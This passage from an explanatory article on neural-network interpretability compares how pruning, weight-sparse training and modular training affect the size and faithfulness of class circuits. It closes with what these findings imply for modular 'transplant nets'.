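| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average class circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average class circuit, share of remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Pruning doubled the modularity gap and then nearly doubled it again, but the circuits for 100 classes became slightly larger and were no less shared. They had about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%, but pruning had removed weights throughout the network, and each circuit still used about the same share of those that remained. Counting only weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the decisions had become much simpler.

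The comparison depends on *matched fidelity*. A circuit that imitates its network badly can be smaller, so Siyu Zhang compared circuits that imitated their networks equally well. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a circuit and its network agree on 90% of pictures and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For American alligators, the original network's circuit had a κ of 0.72, while the lowest κ among the pruned networks' circuits was 0.68. Nodes therefore had to be removed from the original circuit until its κ was no higher than 0.68, which reduced the circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the network.

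Because retraining alone can change a network, Siyu Zhang also gave the original network the same retraining without deleting any weights. Its circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points. Circuits in the network with 70% of its weights removed were another 0.58 points larger, so most of the pruned network's growth came from pruning. However, retraining alone changed how well single units distinguished a class far more than 70% pruning did.

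Siyu Zhang used a *restoration test* to check that the circuits were more than a product of the search. Zhang removed 70% of the original network's weights without retraining, which badly harmed its performance on some classes. For each class, Zhang then restored only the deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the log probability that the network gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the circuit's weights were restored.

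This is strong evidence that the original network's circuits contain what each class depends on. It's weaker evidence about the circuits in the pruned networks, which the test didn't cover. Those networks are also fragile. When Siyu Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average activity, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% version about half, and the 90% version almost none. The circuit search ablates nodes in the same way, so it may keep extra nodes in a fragile network just to keep the network working. With a different form of ablation, the 70% network still had larger circuits, but the 90% network showed no clear difference.

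The 15% figure also depends on how heavily the search penalizes size. Quadrupling that penalty shrank the original network's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, a much bigger effect than pruning had. The pruned networks had larger circuits at every setting, though, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than the sizes themselves. At 15%, the circuit for a single class has about 11,000 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

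### Training with very few weights

Networks that are sparse during training have given quite different results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every layer to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

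The researchers looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string in code with a single or a double quotation mark. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average activity. When they performed the tasks equally well, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could explain how it works. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, which copies information from one place in the text to another, then carries the second unit's value to the end, where the model uses it. Deleting the nodes in such circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, while deleting everything else did not.

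The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list sits inside another list, one model averages a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list, this average should become too weak. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the complete model is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

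Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping these models interpretable is still difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

A small circuit is useful only if the complete network works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The circuits, this time measured by their number of nodes, were usually smaller in the sparse models than in an ordinary one. The advantage was clear in two pronoun tasks and weaker in a question-mark task. But several checks suggested that the circuits didn't match what the models were doing.

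One check used a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although training would not have taught the model this task. The sensible version, which continues with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can build a circuit for a task out of parts that the model uses for other things.

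Nodes also changed roles. One was active for male names in the complete model but had negative values for female names after the search deleted the other nodes. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.

The last check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun depends on the first name, but if the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also find the pronoun by reversing the gender of the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and it often found a circuit that used the second name. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, while the complete model was right 81% of the time, so the model must have used the first name, at least in most cases.

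Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activity. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but ones with around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. The flaw doesn't affect the prediction about long lists, because the researchers tested it on the complete model. It does make the 16-fold difference more doubtful, at least until someone repeats the comparison with a better search method.

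Some of the problem came from LayerNorm, a step in Transformers that rescales activity to a standard size. After the search deletes most nodes, LayerNorm amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. Siyu Zhang limited this amplification. Without the limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than the originals. VGG-16 has no LayerNorm, so this error wouldn't arise in the transplant nets that Zhang and colleagues built.

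### Short connections and separate dictionaries

*Brain-inspired modular training* gives each unit a position in space, penalises long connections, and swaps units to bring connected ones closer together. Nainani (2024) tested it on a small MNIST digit classifier in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. To find a circuit for detecting circles, Nainani copied the activity of single units from the network's run on a picture of an 8 into its run on a 3, and kept the units that moved the output closest to its output for the 8.

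The circuit in the modular network had 1.4% of the possible connections, compared with 13.7% in an ordinary network. But training with only an L1 penalty on the weights, and no spatial layout, reduced this to 4.5%. On a second task, detecting straight lines, the modular circuit matched its network's output no better than the L1 circuit matched its own, within the margin of error.

Even the 1.4% may reflect the network more than the circuit. Nainani kept a chosen number of units in each layer, and the ordinary network's circuits had exactly the same density for both tasks, as expected if that number was fixed. If so, the number of connections in a circuit mainly reflects how many the network had to begin with, and the modular network was the sparsest. Counting weights in a pruned network has the same problem.

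Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, left a language model unchanged and divided the tool used to describe its activity by subject. The tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, describes a network's activity as a few active features from a long list, called a dictionary. Luthra trained one dictionary for all prompts and four smaller ones for separate subjects. With the separate dictionaries, the overlap between features used for prompts on the same subject rose from 55.7% to 71.1%. But these dictionaries had 256 features each instead of 1,024, which leaves less room for two prompts to differ, and Luthra didn't measure the overlap for a single dictionary of 256. Only 6.2% of the features belonged to one subject, compared with 5.0% when prompts went to the dictionaries at random.

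### Whether the timing of the structure matters

Siyu Zhang suggests that the results conflict because a network that has to be sparse or modular while it learns can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning only removes weights after ordinary training has organised the computation.

Other findings are consistent with this. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that single neurons in mixture-of-experts language models, which have separate experts throughout training, respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary models. Rossigneux and Haroun found that groups of neurons that compete during sparse training become modules that can work alone, while the same competition during ordinary dense training produces specialists that rely on each other.

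But the main studies differ in much more than timing. Gao and colleagues tested small language models on choices between two answers, while Siyu Zhang used an image network with 1,000 classes. Gao and colleagues also counted edges, and by that count pruning makes circuits smaller too. Drori's result helps because sparse training usually gave circuits with fewer nodes as well, but that result depends on a search that Drori doesn't trust. Golechha and colleagues trained an image network whose task is closer to that of Siyu Zhang's, but the network is tiny and they counted only parameters.

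Siyu Zhang also cites a counterexample by Yan and colleagues, who rewrote the weights of already trained language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits at matched fidelity. A simpler description can therefore be available after ordinary training. Siyu Zhang points out that this method creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones. That may be the more important difference, since Saha and colleagues found functions that were separate in combinations of units but not in single units.

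The explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. Siyu Zhang proposes training the same vision Transformer with sparse weights from the start and comparing its circuits with those of the pruned versions.

### What this means for a transplant net

No one appears to have measured circuits in a transplant net. Its builders train the parts in the ordinary way and add the modular structure afterwards, so it is closer to the pruned networks than to the sparse ones. If Siyu Zhang's explanation is right, we have little reason to expect simpler circuits. Only the adapter learns with the modular structure in place, and back-distillation does not reward it for using few connections.

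Unlike pruning, transplanting doesn't reduce the number of weights. In the published experiments, the path for classifying cats consisted of the bottom layers of one VGG-16, nearly all of another, and an adapter between them, which made it slightly larger than an ordinary cat classifier. The wiring prevents the cat circuit from including any part of the horse module, but this excludes only a few shallow layers.

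The circuits for cats and horses might also overlap more than in an ordinary network with many classes, because both paths lead into the same dog module and end at the same output unit. The adapters have to make both animals acceptable to a module that was trained to accept dogs, so the two circuits could be almost identical above the adapters. One explanation could then cover both animals, which might make inspection easier, but the circuits would be largely shared rather than separate.

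Measuring circuits as a share of the whole net would make modular nets look simpler than they are. In a net with five task modules, each nearly as large as VGG-16, any one path uses only about a fifth of the weights. A cat circuit would look five times smaller than in a separate cat classifier, even if the computation were identical. Experimenters should therefore count the nodes in each circuit, and compare the transplant net with the teacher net at matched fidelity.

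They would also need a control for the adapter, which itself adds nodes. Zhang and colleagues' first experiment provides one, because they put an adapter between two halves of the same network. If the cat circuit had 1,000 nodes in the teacher, 1,050 in this control and 1,400 in the transplant net (invented numbers), most of the extra nodes would come from joining parts of different networks.

Builders could try to get simpler modules by training the teacher networks with sparse weights or a clusterability loss. But they would then have to train every teacher from scratch, which takes much more compute with sparse weights, and they could no longer transplant parts from existing ordinary networks.
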